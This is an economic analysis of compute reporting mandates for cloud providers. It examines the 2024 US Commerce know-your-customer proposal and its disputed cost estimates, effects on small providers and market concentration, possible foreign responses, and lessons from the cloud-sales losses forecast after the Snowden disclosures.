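# Competitiveness and market-structure effects of compute reporting mandates

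## What compute reporting rules ask and how they could move customers

Under a compute reporting mandate, a company that rents out computing power must by law identify its customers, or report certain customers or workloads to a government. Governments want such rules for two reasons. Criminals and spies rent servers, launch attacks from them, and move on before investigators can identify the renters. Companies also no longer need to own chips to train a large AI model, because they can rent them, often from another country. Banks have long had a similar duty, called "know your customer" (KYC), to check who a customer is, and often who owns it, before or while serving it.

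In the United States, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021 to draft identity checks for foreign cloud customers. An order from President Biden in October 2023 added reports on the training of large AI models, and Commerce published a proposal covering both in January 2024. Critics of such rules make three economic claims: they drive foreign customers to providers elsewhere, burden small providers more than the largest ones, and lead other countries to write their own rules. All three claims are plausible, but effects of other causes can easily be mistaken for evidence of them, so it helps to decide early what would count as support.

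### Who sells computing power

Most of these rules concern infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the renting of processors, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. The largest sellers are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gave estimates by the market researcher Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026, when businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure:

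| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, came next with 3%. Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2% each, and a dozen others had about 1%. These figures cover more than IaaS, because Synergy also counts software platforms and privately hosted clouds. In the public cloud alone, the top three have a higher share, with 67% of second-quarter sales, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). The United States makes up 44% of the world market, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026), so more than half of the spending providers compete for is elsewhere.

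CoreWeave is the best known of the neoclouds, newer and smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Others are Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale. Neocloud revenue passed $25 billion in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). Neoclouds had 5% of the whole cloud market and a much larger share of the AI part, according to the same firm's *Cloud Market Annual Revenue Run Rate Topped Half a Trillion Dollars* (2026). They compete with the hyperscalers, but many hyperscalers are also their biggest customers, according to TBR's *5 Ways Neocloud Will Disrupt the Original Cloud Disruptors*, so some of a neocloud's chips reach their final users under Microsoft's or Google's contracts.

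Small hosts rent out ordinary virtual servers, and resellers buy capacity from a provider and sell it under their own contracts. Nobody has a good count of either group. For its proposal, Commerce identified about 25 direct providers in the United States. It then set an upper bound of 1,837 affected firms by adding every US telecommunications reseller, but conceded that most of those resellers probably sell no cloud capacity.

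### What a mandate requires of them

The most complete American model for compute reporting rules is still *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It would impose four duties.

- **Identify.** The provider collects each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the internet addresses from which the customer runs the account. For a company it must also identify the beneficial owners: individuals who hold at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it.
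- **Verify.** The provider checks the identity of foreign customers and foreign owners, with documents or by other means, until it can form a reasonable belief about who they are.
- **Keep records.** It stores the evidence for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.
- **Report.** It certifies its procedures to Commerce every year, and tells Commerce when a foreign person uses its service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

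The proposal would require providers to verify only foreign customers, but they would have to question every customer to find out who is foreign. Resellers complicate this because the original provider may never see the end user. American resellers would carry the duties themselves. American providers would be responsible for their foreign resellers, as the law firm DWT pointed out, and would have 30 days to drop any that failed to run proper checks. According to DWT, the maximum civil fine would be $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

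### Reports, licenses and bans

Under a reporting duty, the provider may still make the sale, as long as it checks the customer and files the required reports. A license requirement forbids the sale unless the government permits it, and a ban forbids it with no option to apply for permission.

The newest American rule relies mainly on licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, requires a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

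The same rule contains a reporting duty. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license too, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, in which case the exporter need only file reports. A Malaysian neocloud and an American hyperscaler could therefore buy identical chips for neighboring sites, and only the Malaysian firm's chips would need a license. If the Malaysian firm then lost business to the American one, the license requirement would be the likely cause, and the loss would be weak evidence about the effects of reporting. Licenses can also include KYC duties, as in the US licensing terms for certain chip exports to China, printed in the Federal Register, which require the recipient to run strict checks on remote users.

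Besides requiring paperwork, the 2024 proposal would let the Commerce Secretary take "special measures", which means prohibiting or restricting accounts held by a particular foreign person or by people in an entire foreign jurisdiction.

Losing a customer to a ban does not show that paperwork drives customers away. If a Chinese AI company leaves a data center in Johor because the operator could not get a license, the company might still have been willing to complete any form required. The effects of licensing are harder to interpret because a customer may leave after a refusal or because it is tired of waiting for a decision, and only the wait resembles the burden of reporting.

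### Customer diversion

The first claim is that a reporting duty causes foreign customers to buy from providers outside the rule when they would otherwise have bought from providers under it. A falling foreign share is not enough to establish this, because the share might have fallen without the rule.

Some customers would have reasons to leave. A company may not want a foreign government to be able to learn who owns it, how it pays, and that it is training a large model. Delay matters to anyone used to opening an account in minutes with an email address and a card. The most serious reason is probably fear of being cut off, because a special measure under the 2024 proposal would take effect 30 days after publication, and few firms can move their operations to another cloud in a month. When Commerce first asked for comments in 2021, some respondents warned that foreign customers might move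 to companies based abroad. As the Bureau of Industry and Security summarized it, that warning concerned the threat of special measures, and an argument about a possible ban does not automatically apply to identity checks and reports.

Customers also have reasons to stay. Moving is expensive once a firm has stored large amounts of data with one provider, built its software around that provider's tools and trained its staff on them. Chips are also scarce. Synergy Research Group found that demand for AI computing exceeded what the hyperscalers could supply, and a customer can't move to a provider that has no capacity to rent. Leaving also achieves little if the rival checks identities too, either because its own government requires it or to keep out fraudsters.

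These reasons apply more to some customers than to others. Someone renting a ten-dollar virtual server can switch providers in an afternoon and has many alternatives. A laboratory that needs thousands of linked AI chips for months has few sellers to choose from and has probably signed a long contract. So if diversion happens, it should appear first among small, ordinary accounts. Identity checks would cover those accounts, but reports on large AI training runs would not.

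Good evidence for the claim would be a fall in covered providers' foreign sales, relative to their domestic sales, that begins when the duty takes effect and is matched by gains at uncovered rivals. The evidence would be stronger if sales fell more sharply among the customers who face the most checking. Surveys in which customers say they might leave are much weaker evidence. The best evidence against the claim would be steady foreign sales while uncovered rivals have spare capacity and similar prices. If those rivals are sold out, steady sales are weak evidence, because customers might leave only once the shortage ends.

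The 2024 proposal does not count the foreign subsidiaries of American providers as American providers. A customer might therefore avoid the check by moving an account to such a subsidiary, provided the subsidiary was not acting as a foreign reseller. The American firm would still keep the business.

### The heavier burden on small providers

The second claim has two parts that people often conflate. The first, that complying costs small providers more per dollar of sales, is arithmetic. The second is a prediction that this difference is large enough to push some of them out of the market, or to make them stop serving foreign customers.

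The arithmetic fits in one line:

**compliance cost per unit sold = F/q + v**

Here F is the fixed cost of compliance, q is the quantity sold, and v is the cost of checking per unit. The Bureau estimated about two weeks for a manager to write the identification program and 8 to 24 hours a year to review and certify it, both of which count toward F. It estimated 20 minutes to identify, verify and record a customer, which counts toward v.

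In this invented example, the fixed cost F is $400,000 a year and the variable cost v is 0.1 cents per dollar of sales. A provider with $20 million in annual sales pays 2 cents per dollar in fixed cost ($400,000 divided by $20 million) and 2.1 cents in total. A provider with $100 billion in annual sales pays 0.0004 cents per dollar in fixed cost and about 0.1 cents in total. The smaller provider therefore pays about 21 times as much per dollar of sales.

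Giving both firms the same F is unrealistic, because the large firm has more products, countries and lawyers. But if its fixed cost were a hundred times larger, at $40 million, its total would still be only 0.14 cents per dollar. Its fixed cost would have to reach $2 billion a year to match the small firm's 2 cents per dollar.

The checking cost v, however, depends on how large the customers are, not how large the provider is. If a 20-minute check costs $20, again an invented figure, that is 20 cents per dollar of revenue from a customer who spends $100 a year and two thousandths of a cent from one who spends $1 million. So v could hurt a host with thousands of tiny foreign accounts far more than F would, but it would barely affect a neocloud that sells nearly everything to a handful of AI companies. Both can count as small providers, so a study that averaged their results would misstate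 the effect on each.

A high F also makes a firm reconsider whether to enter or stay in the business, while a high v makes it reconsider which customers are worth having. If an account worth $100 a year also exposes the firm to a possible fine of $250,000, refusing the account can seem sensible even though the law allows the firm to serve it. Economists of regulation call this overcompliance. Its usual form is de-risking, where a firm turns away a whole country or class of customers. From outside, de-risking can look like customer diversion, even though the provider made the decision rather than the customer.

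If small providers lose customers to larger ones, the market should become more concentrated. The common measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in percent, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest closes and all its customers go to the largest, the shares become 50, 30 and 20 percent and the index rises to 3,800.

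Based on Synergy's rounded shares for the third quarter of 2026, the world cloud market has a concentration score of about 1,360. The market has been getting less concentrated. The five firms in the table contribute 1,325 points, down from 1,435 a year earlier, mostly because Amazon's share fell. Any estimate of a mandate's effect would have to account for that trend.

The index can mislead here in two ways. Because it squares market shares, tiny firms barely affect it. If a hundred hosts with 0.01% of the market each closed and Amazon took all their customers, the index would rise by only 53 points. The index can also fall when the mandate diverts customers. If Amazon lost three percentage points of market share to many small foreign hosts, the worldwide index would fall by nearly 150 points, and someone who looked only at that number might conclude that the mandate had helped competition.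 A fair test has to track the small covered providers themselves.

The claim would gain support if small firms spent a larger share of revenue on compliance than large firms, and then closed, sold themselves or withdrew from foreign business more often than similar firms outside the rule. Similar exit rates in both groups would count against the prediction, even if small firms did spend the larger share. Exits alone would not support the claim, because neoclouds are heading for mergers anyway. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*, reported the research firm GlobalData's view that neoclouds spend far more cash than they generate, and that those without strong backers will have to merge or find a buyer.

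### Answering rules abroad

The third claim is that a mandate in one country causes others to adopt rules they would not otherwise have adopted. A foreign law that merely came after the American rule is weak evidence for this, since governments worry about the same hackers and AI models and may write similar laws independently. Better evidence would be a foreign law whose drafters cited the American rule as their reason, or a bill that was stuck until the American rule appeared. A law that was well advanced before the American rule counts against the claim, as does one whose record suggests another motive, such as concern about American surveillance powers or a wish to build up local industry.

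The effect also depends on how other governments respond. A government might shut American providers out of public contracts, which would cost them sales and add to diversion. Or it might copy the American checks, which would have roughly the opposite effect, because customers who switched providers to avoid the paperwork would face it again. Some governments may copy the checks under pressure. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. If Malaysia or Thailand now wrote KYC duties for its own data centers, it would be responding to the American rules in a way the United States had asked for.

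## The 2024 Commerce proposal and its disputed costs

Commerce published its proposal on January 29, 2024, and took comments until April 29. No provider has had to comply with it, so nobody can compare foreign sales before and after compliance. The evidence consists of an official cost estimate and replies from trade groups whose members would pay to comply.

### Where the proposal stands

The proposal rests on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021. It covers identity checks on foreign customers and the power to restrict accounts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added reporting on AI training and required American providers to make their foreign resellers check identities.

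Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but kept his own 2021 order. In March 2026 he extended for another year the national emergency under which he had issued it. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) lists both orders and marks only Biden's as revoked. Commerce could therefore still finalize the identity checks under the 2021 order, but it would need some other authority for the AI reports and probably for the reseller duty.

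Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the proposal. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, though the entry relies on a copy from March 2025.

Commerce's latest step on rented computing, the license rule of November 2026, has a different purpose. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security had held that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside its export regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that gap to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The data-center license requirement applies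 to advanced chips and related items, as Morrison Foerster explained, so a company that rents out ordinary servers takes on no general duty to identify its customers.

### What the proposal would cover

The cost of the 2024 proposal depends heavily on which services count as IaaS. The Bureau of Industry and Security included any service, even a free trial, on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined", from a small virtual server to a whole rented machine. In its commentary, the Bureau also counted proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages near their readers. It excluded domain name registration.

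An American provider would also have to collect each foreign reseller's customer identification program (CIP), the written procedure for checking customers, and give it to Commerce on request.

The duty to report AI training would apply if a provider knew, or had good reason to believe, that a foreign person's transaction could result in a large model useful for cyberattacks. In one of the Bureau's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and provides part of the investment as computing credits. The American company must report the deal if it has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model. The Bureau left the technical definition of such a model to later notices, so in 2024 nobody could work out how many reports providers would have to file.

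### How the Bureau reached its range

The Bureau put the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. It added up seven items, spreading one-time costs over ten years. With a discount rate of 7%, the yearly amounts are:

| Cost item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing a CIP | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
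| Updating the CIP | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Certifying it every year | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Teaching foreign resellers the rules | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Handling reports from resellers and on AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| **Total** | **$276,633** | **$171,710,283** |

The low end of the published range comes from a second version that uses a 3% discount rate, and the high end comes from this one. The choice of rate makes little difference because most of the costs recur every year.

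The Bureau calculated every item by multiplying working hours by an hourly rate. It used $118 for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer, double the average wage for each job to allow for benefits and overhead. Its estimate for checking a customer is $39, which covers only twenty minutes of the manager's time.

The high total is about 620 times the low one. Most of that gap comes from the number of firms. At the low end the Bureau took its 25 direct providers and assumed that a fifth of them already had adequate procedures, which left 20. At the high end it charged all 1,837 firms. The cost per firm also differs, at about $13,800 in the low case and $93,500 in the high one:

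**92 times as many firms × 6.8 times the cost per firm ≈ 620**

The range is wide mainly because Commerce knew little about who sells cloud capacity. A good count of providers would remove most of the spread, even if the rule stayed the same.

The rest of the gap comes mostly from customer checks and CIP updates, which together make up 84% of the high total. The Bureau assumed that each firm would open 100 new accounts a year subject to the rule in the low case and 1,000 in the high case. Across all firms, that comes to 2,000 new accounts a year in the low case and 1.84 million in the high case. The low number is hard to believe, since Amazon alone surely opens more than 2,000 foreign accounts a year. The high number may also be too low. If American providers opened 5 million such accounts a year, the checks alone would cost $195 million at the Bureau's own price, more than its maximum for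 all seven items combined.

The high end of the range probably includes far too many firms and may include too few customers. These errors may not cancel out, so the true figure could fall outside the range.

The Bureau's estimate omits several costs. It includes no money for software, an outside identity-checking service or secure storage of the records. It covers checks on new accounts only, although the 2021 order also applies to people who already have accounts. It excludes what foreign resellers would spend on their own programs, because those costs would fall on foreign firms. The Bureau also assumed that each provider would spend a flat $15,730 on teaching resellers, regardless of how many it has.

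The Bureau said it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because only the providers have that information. It said that four large providers dominate the market and that the number of small ones was difficult to determine. It nevertheless rejected an exclusion for small firms, on security grounds. The Bureau's estimate of its own staff costs also does not match its stated inputs. It multiplied 500 notifications by two employees, ten hours each and $102.30 an hour, which comes to $1,023,000, but it printed $409,200.

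The most important gap in the cost analysis for competitiveness is that no item covers lost customers. The Bureau summarized the 2021 warnings about lost business in the same document, but in the cost analysis it assumed that foreign resellers would comply and expected no effect beyond the cost of compliance. The proposal would require the Commerce Secretary to consider "significant competitive disadvantage" before imposing a special measure, but the Bureau made no such assessment of the routine checks.

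That omission could easily outweigh everything in the table. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud services at a rate of about $410 billion a year, based on Synergy Research Group's figures for the third quarter of 2026. If the mandate cost them 0.04% of those sales, the lost revenue would match the Bureau's highest estimate of the paperwork cost. Lost revenue overstates lost profit, and these sales include more than IaaS. But even if the firms kept only 30 cents of each dollar as profit, losing about 0.14% of sales would reduce their profit by as much as that estimate.

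### The coalition's higher figures

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small or medium-sized cloud providers, data centers, web hosts and domain companies, gave the most detailed reply on costs. It argued that the Bureau had underestimated the number of firms, the number of accounts and the cost of each check.

For the number of firms, the coalition pointed to a Census category for hosting and data processing that contains more than 17,000 entities. If each paid the Bureau's high estimate of the cost per firm, the total would be about $1.6 billion a year. Many of those entities surely sell nothing that would count as IaaS, so this figure has the same weakness as the Bureau's count of 1,837. The coalition's better point is that the definition of IaaS is too vague for anyone to count the firms it covers. It argued that a blogging platform might qualify on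 a broad reading. The Bureau had also counted content delivery networks, though the coalition argued that their customers can't run software in any meaningful sense.

The coalition disputed the Bureau's estimate of how many new accounts would need a check each year by citing an estimate of nearly 200 million live websites. That figure covers existing sites in all countries and with all hosts, so it includes sites that would not add to the Bureau's count, such as one hosted on a German server since 2015. The coalition was probably right that the Bureau's figure of 1,000 per firm is too low for a large host, but it offered no usable replacement.

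The coalition put the cost of a review at $500 to $4,500 instead of $39. It took this range from a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews and has an interest in showing that they are expensive. In the same survey, banks reported spending 31 to 210 days on a review. Nearly all had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees on the work, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month.

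The reviews behind those numbers seem to be a very different task from opening a cloud account. In the most efficient combination, 500 employees complete 4,000 reviews a month, which is eight per employee, or one every two and a half working days. A bank might need that long to trace a corporate client's owners and judge the money-laundering risk. It could hardly spend that long on each person who opens a current account, and a web host would have even less reason to.

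The coalition also reported one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work, costing more than $1 million, to set up a program. The Bureau allowed $9,440 for writing one. The coalition had a stake in the outcome and didn't name the member or break down the sum, so the figure is anecdotal. But the Bureau did leave out real engineering work. Most providers built their sign-up pages to take payment, and they would have to add a step that collects identity documents, compares them with a live picture of the customer and stores the results safely.

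A $1 million set-up cost comes to about $133,000 a year when spread over ten years by the Bureau's method. That is 6.7% of revenue for a host with $2 million in annual sales and 0.7% for one with $20 million. If the member's estimate is roughly right, the set-up cost would hurt very small hosts badly and mid-sized ones only slightly. A ready-made service could reduce the cost. The proposal would also let a provider adopt another provider's CIP, though that would save more on drafting than on engineering.

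Adding the $1 million for automation to the $4,500 for each manual review counts the cost of two alternative systems. In describing the engineering work, the coalition assumed that the provider would hire an identity-verification company and connect its sign-up page to that company's system. A provider that had done so would pay the vendor's price for each ordinary check and would rarely need an employee to spend days on one.

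### What a thousand new accounts would cost

Neither the Bureau nor the coalition estimated the cost of an automated check. The example below uses an illustrative cost of $2 and compares it with the three disputed figures. It also assumes a small hosting customer who pays $10 a month ($120 a year) and an AI company with a $10 million annual contract.

| Cost per check | Cost of 1,000 checks | Share of the hosting customer's first-year payments | Share of one year of the AI contract |
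|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2,000 | 1.7% | 0.00002% |
| $39 | $39,000 | 33% | 0.0004% |
| $500 | $500,000 | 417% | 0.005% |
| $4,500 | $4.5 million | 3,750% | 0.045% |

The dispute over the cost of a check makes no practical difference for the AI contract. The coalition's figures are most believable for this kind of customer, which might have layers of foreign owners and need a $4,500 review, but the provider would barely notice that expense.

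Even at the Bureau's figure, the checks would be expensive for the small host. A thousand new customers bring in $120,000 in their first year, and checking them would cost $39,000, or $39 each. If the host keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, it earns $24 a year from each customer and needs more than 19 months to recover the cost of one check. At $500 per check, it would need more than 20 years, so it would turn foreign customers away instead of paying.

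Free trials raise the cost of checks per paying customer, because the host would also have to check people who never pay. If one trial user in ten becomes a customer, a $39 check on each user costs $390 per paying customer.

Most of the difficulty disappears if each check costs $2, and even checking trial users would then cost only $20 per paying customer. The burden on small hosts therefore depends heavily on whether a cheap automated check would satisfy the law. The Bureau would allow providers to adapt their methods to the risk. The coalition replied that the text doesn't specify when a provider has done enough, and that the threat of fines would push cautious firms toward heavier checks than they need. That seems plausible, since a small firm with no compliance lawyer can't easily judge what counts as a reasonable belief about a customer's identity.

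The Bureau's estimate of 20 minutes for each AI training report has a similar weakness. The coalition objected that providers don't monitor what customers run on their machines, so they would have to rely on what customers tell them. Filling in the form may well take 20 minutes, but the Bureau gave no separate estimate for finding out whether a form is necessary, which could take much longer.

### What commenters said about lost business

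The coalition said the rule could push customers abroad in several ways. Some people dislike giving personal details to a host, and foreign rivals could charge less because they wouldn't have to rebuild their sign-up systems. The coalition expected the largest effect to come from requiring corporate customers to disclose who owns them and keep that information current, so it predicted the greatest damage among providers that serve large businesses.

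Large businesses may well resent the questions more than other customers, but they also find it harder to leave. The coalition did not estimate how many customers would leave, and it cited no customer that had left an American provider over an identity check.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, raised similar fears. In its comments, Voci (2024) warned that the rule would weaken American providers in Europe and help Chinese providers that sell below cost in emerging markets. He also wrote that cloud providers outside the United States generally don't verify identities, and that the industry has no international standards like those for banks. If he is right, customers could avoid the checks by using one of many foreign providers. But he offered no survey of those providers' practices, and he acknowledged that the Chamber knew of no academic, government or industry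 analysis comparing identity checks in cloud computing and banking.

Voci also called the checks "cost prohibitive" for small firms and new entrants, arguing that they would need entirely new compliance teams, as banks have. A large bank is a poor model for a small host, for the same reasons that the Fenergo figures are a poor guide, but the Bureau's estimate of a few weeks' work a year is probably too low.

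Larger technology companies had taken part in the first round of comments in 2021. Microsoft and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, both described how providers already look for abuse, such as by using dedicated teams of experts and comparing an account's activity with its past behavior. The coalition later cited these comments to argue that identity checks would take money away from this work. This security argument bears on competition only because small providers, unlike large ones, may be unable to afford both.

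According to the Bureau, many of the 21 comments Commerce received in 2021 favored record-keeping duties across a wide range of services, and some opposed any exemptions. Commenters generally supported checks on all prospective customers, though most also expected them to burden providers. The coalition recounted that the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, argued for a definition broad enough to include web hosting and domain registration. The studios presumably want to know who runs pirate sites. They would benefit from the checks without paying for them, so their support is weak evidence about the cost.

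### The advisory committee's warning about allies

The coalition and the Chamber both relied on a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives. The committee concluded that identity checks on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse of American servers and might increase "friction with key U.S. allies", whose help the United States needs against cyberattacks. According to the coalition, the committee recommended that the government develop best practices before considering the checks.

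An official committee gave this warning before Commerce published the proposal, so it wasn't reacting to the details of the rule. But its members come from the industries that would bear some of the cost. The committee also said that nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of policies that try to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones. Its prediction that the checks would fail is therefore about as poorly supported as Commerce's hope that they would work.

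The passage about allies names no country or potential law, but Voci described a more specific mechanism. In Schrems II, the EU's highest court had struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, and European regulators had since examined American cloud companies closely. The European Commission approved a replacement agreement in July 2023. Voci argued that if American providers then began collecting identity records on European customers for US investigators, European governments might doubt American promises on privacy and respond in ways that hurt American firms.

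The Bureau replied briefly to the privacy concern, writing that it had tried to keep the proposal consistent with international obligations, since either the law didn't protect the information in question or an exemption would apply. A European regulator might not accept that reasoning, but none has had to decide because the checks never began.

Voci also listed European policies that could shut out American cloud providers, including France's SecNumCloud security standard and the Gaia-X cloud project. He presented them as a reason not to provoke Europe further. But European governments were already pursuing these policies when Commerce's checks were only a proposal, which is evidence against blaming the proposal for Europe's rules.

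## Cloud sales after the Snowden disclosures

American firms lost some foreign business in the dispute over US legal powers that followed the 2013 Snowden disclosures, which also produced the best-known forecast of how much they would lose. The groups that opposed the 2024 proposal, by contrast, named no customer that had left because of an identity check.

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents about the National Security Agency (NSA) from Edward Snowden, a US government contractor. According to Out-Law News, some of the documents described PRISM, a program that reportedly let the agency collect data directly from the servers of American technology companies, including Microsoft and Google.

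PRISM concerned the contents of customers' files, which most people would guard more closely than their billing details, so the episode is a good test of whether foreign customers leave because they distrust the US government. It provides little evidence on whether they leave because of paperwork, since the disclosures added none.

### How Castro reached $22 to $35 billion

In August 2013 an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, tried to put a price on the lost trust. Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, estimated that American cloud providers would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion in sales from 2014 to 2016. The calculation for each year is a single multiplication:

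**lost sales = cloud market outside the US × (expected US share − reduced US share)**

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market outside the US | $75.9 billion | $84.8 billion | $113.9 billion |
| US share without the disclosures | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| US share, low-loss case | 80% | 73% | 65% |
| US share, high-loss case | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Lost sales, low-loss case | $3.8 billion | $6.4 billion | $11.4 billion |
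| Lost sales, high-loss case | $3.8 billion | $8.5 billion | $22.8 billion |

Castro described these cases as losing 10% and 20% of the foreign market, but he meant percentage points. A fall from 75% to 65% would reduce American firms' foreign sales in 2016 by 13%, and a fall to 55% would reduce them by 27%. He also expected the American share to drop by ten points between 2014 and 2016 even without the disclosures, but didn't show how he estimated that decline. A measured share of 65% in 2016 could therefore have meant either that the low forecast was right or that rivals had caught up faster than he expected.

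The reduced shares rest mainly on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The group posted an open invitation on its website, *Official CSA Snowden/NSA/Patriot Act Survey* (2013), asking members to answer "a few short questions". It received 456 responses in two weeks from a membership of about 48,000, according to AFP's *US tech firms losing business over PRISM* (2013). Only 222 came from outside the United States, 138 of them from Europe, according to Kaplan's *U.S. cloud under suspicion after Snowden NSA leaks* (2013). Of the 207 people who answered the main question for foreigners, 56% said their company would be less likely to use an American provider, 10% said it had already canceled a project with one, and 31% saw no effect.

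That 10% is about 21 people. They chose to take part within weeks of the first news stories, and members of a security organization probably worry about spying more than the average cloud buyer. A canceled project is also weak evidence of a change in spending, because a company can drop one project and keep the rest of its business where it is.

Castro conceded that the data were "still thin", but he used these answers directly to estimate a loss of 10 to 20% of the foreign market. The lower figure matches the share of respondents who had canceled something, but nothing in the survey corresponds to the higher one.

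His only evidence about actual sales came from Artmotion, a Swiss hosting company, which reported that its revenue rose 45% in the month after the disclosures. Customers leaving American providers would be expected to raise revenue at rivals outside American jurisdiction, but this figure covers only one company for one month.

### Forrester's $180 billion and ITIF's update

The research firm Forrester soon replied that Castro's estimate was too low. In Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, the total reached $180 billion by 2016, from four parts:

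- $35 billion was Castro's own high estimate.
- $10 billion was business that American companies would give to foreign providers for their operations abroad.
- $35 billion was what non-American cloud providers would lose because customers feared spying by other governments too.
- $100 billion came from extending that fear to the rest of hosting and outsourcing, which Forrester expected to be three times the size of the cloud market.

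Only the first two parts, totaling $45 billion, would be lost sales for American cloud providers. Foreign firms would lose the other $135 billion, even though they should gain if customers leave American providers to avoid American law. Forrester itself called this scenario "probably unrealistic", because most companies would find it too costly or complex to leave.

Others left out those qualifications when they repeated the number. *Impact of NSA Surveillance on US Cloud Providers Not as Bad* (Henderson, 2015) described the $180 billion as a prediction about American cloud providers alone.

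Two years later, Castro and McQuinn (2015) wrote in ITIF's *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* that the damage would "likely far exceed" $35 billion. They made no new calculation, and their claim now covered the whole American technology industry, so even a much larger loss would not have shown that the cloud forecast was too low. Castro told Fortune (2015) that they couldn't put a ceiling on the losses because there was no end in sight.

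### The business that American firms lost

The 2015 update is more useful for its examples. Castro and McQuinn reported that the German government dropped Verizon as the internet provider for several departments because it feared the NSA could spy on its officials. Brazil chose Sweden's Saab instead of Boeing for a fighter jet contract, also because of concerns about the NSA. A large German insurer decided against using Salesforce, an American online software company, to manage its customer database.

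Of these three, only the insurer was a private cloud customer. A government protecting its own officials' communications has a much stronger reason to switch than a retailer renting servers for its website. Castro and McQuinn also pointed to a $124 million loss at Salesforce in the quarter after the disclosures, but a company can lose money while its sales grow if it spends heavily.

The example closest to a compute mandate is ServInt, a web host in Virginia. Its international business shrank from 60% of the total to nearly 30%, which ITIF attributed to European outrage. The size of the loss depends on what happened to its American sales. If ServInt started with $60 in foreign sales for every $40 at home, and the $40 stayed the same, foreign sales would have fallen to about $17, a loss of more than 70%. If foreign sales instead stayed at $60, American sales would have risen to $140. The first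 explanation seems likelier for a small host, and it fits the expectation that customers with small, ordinary accounts would leave first. But we can't tell how common this was from one host's experience without figures for similar hosts abroad.

Other firms kept customers at some expense. Birst, which sold business software over the internet, found that European companies didn't want their data stored in North America, so it took on a European partner to serve them.

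Castro and McQuinn also blamed the disclosures for new rules abroad, such as requirements to keep data in local data centers. But they also said many governments were using public anger as cover for protecting local industry, which suggests that some of those rules would have come anyway. France put €150 million into two domestic cloud companies, but Castro's 2013 report mentions an earlier French investment of €135 million in a cloud joint venture. In 2011, the head of Deutsche Telekom's T-Systems was already promoting a German cloud beyond the reach of American law.

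### Why growing sales do not settle the matter

American cloud sales kept growing. Revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud services rose 147% in the year to the second quarter of 2014, according to Capacity Media. By late 2026 Amazon, Microsoft and Google were taking in $410 billion a year from cloud services, roughly twice what Castro had expected the entire world market to be worth in 2016.

None of this refutes Castro's forecast, in which sales also grow. Even in his high-loss case, American firms' foreign sales rise from $60.7 billion in 2014 to $62.6 billion in 2016. The loss is the gap between that last figure and the $85.4 billion he expected without the disclosures.

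Fast growth can easily hide such a gap. Suppose half of Azure's sales would have been foreign, and the disclosures reduced that half by 13%. Without the disclosures, Azure's sales would then have grown by about 165% instead of 147%, and nobody could have detected the loss from the reported growth rate alone.

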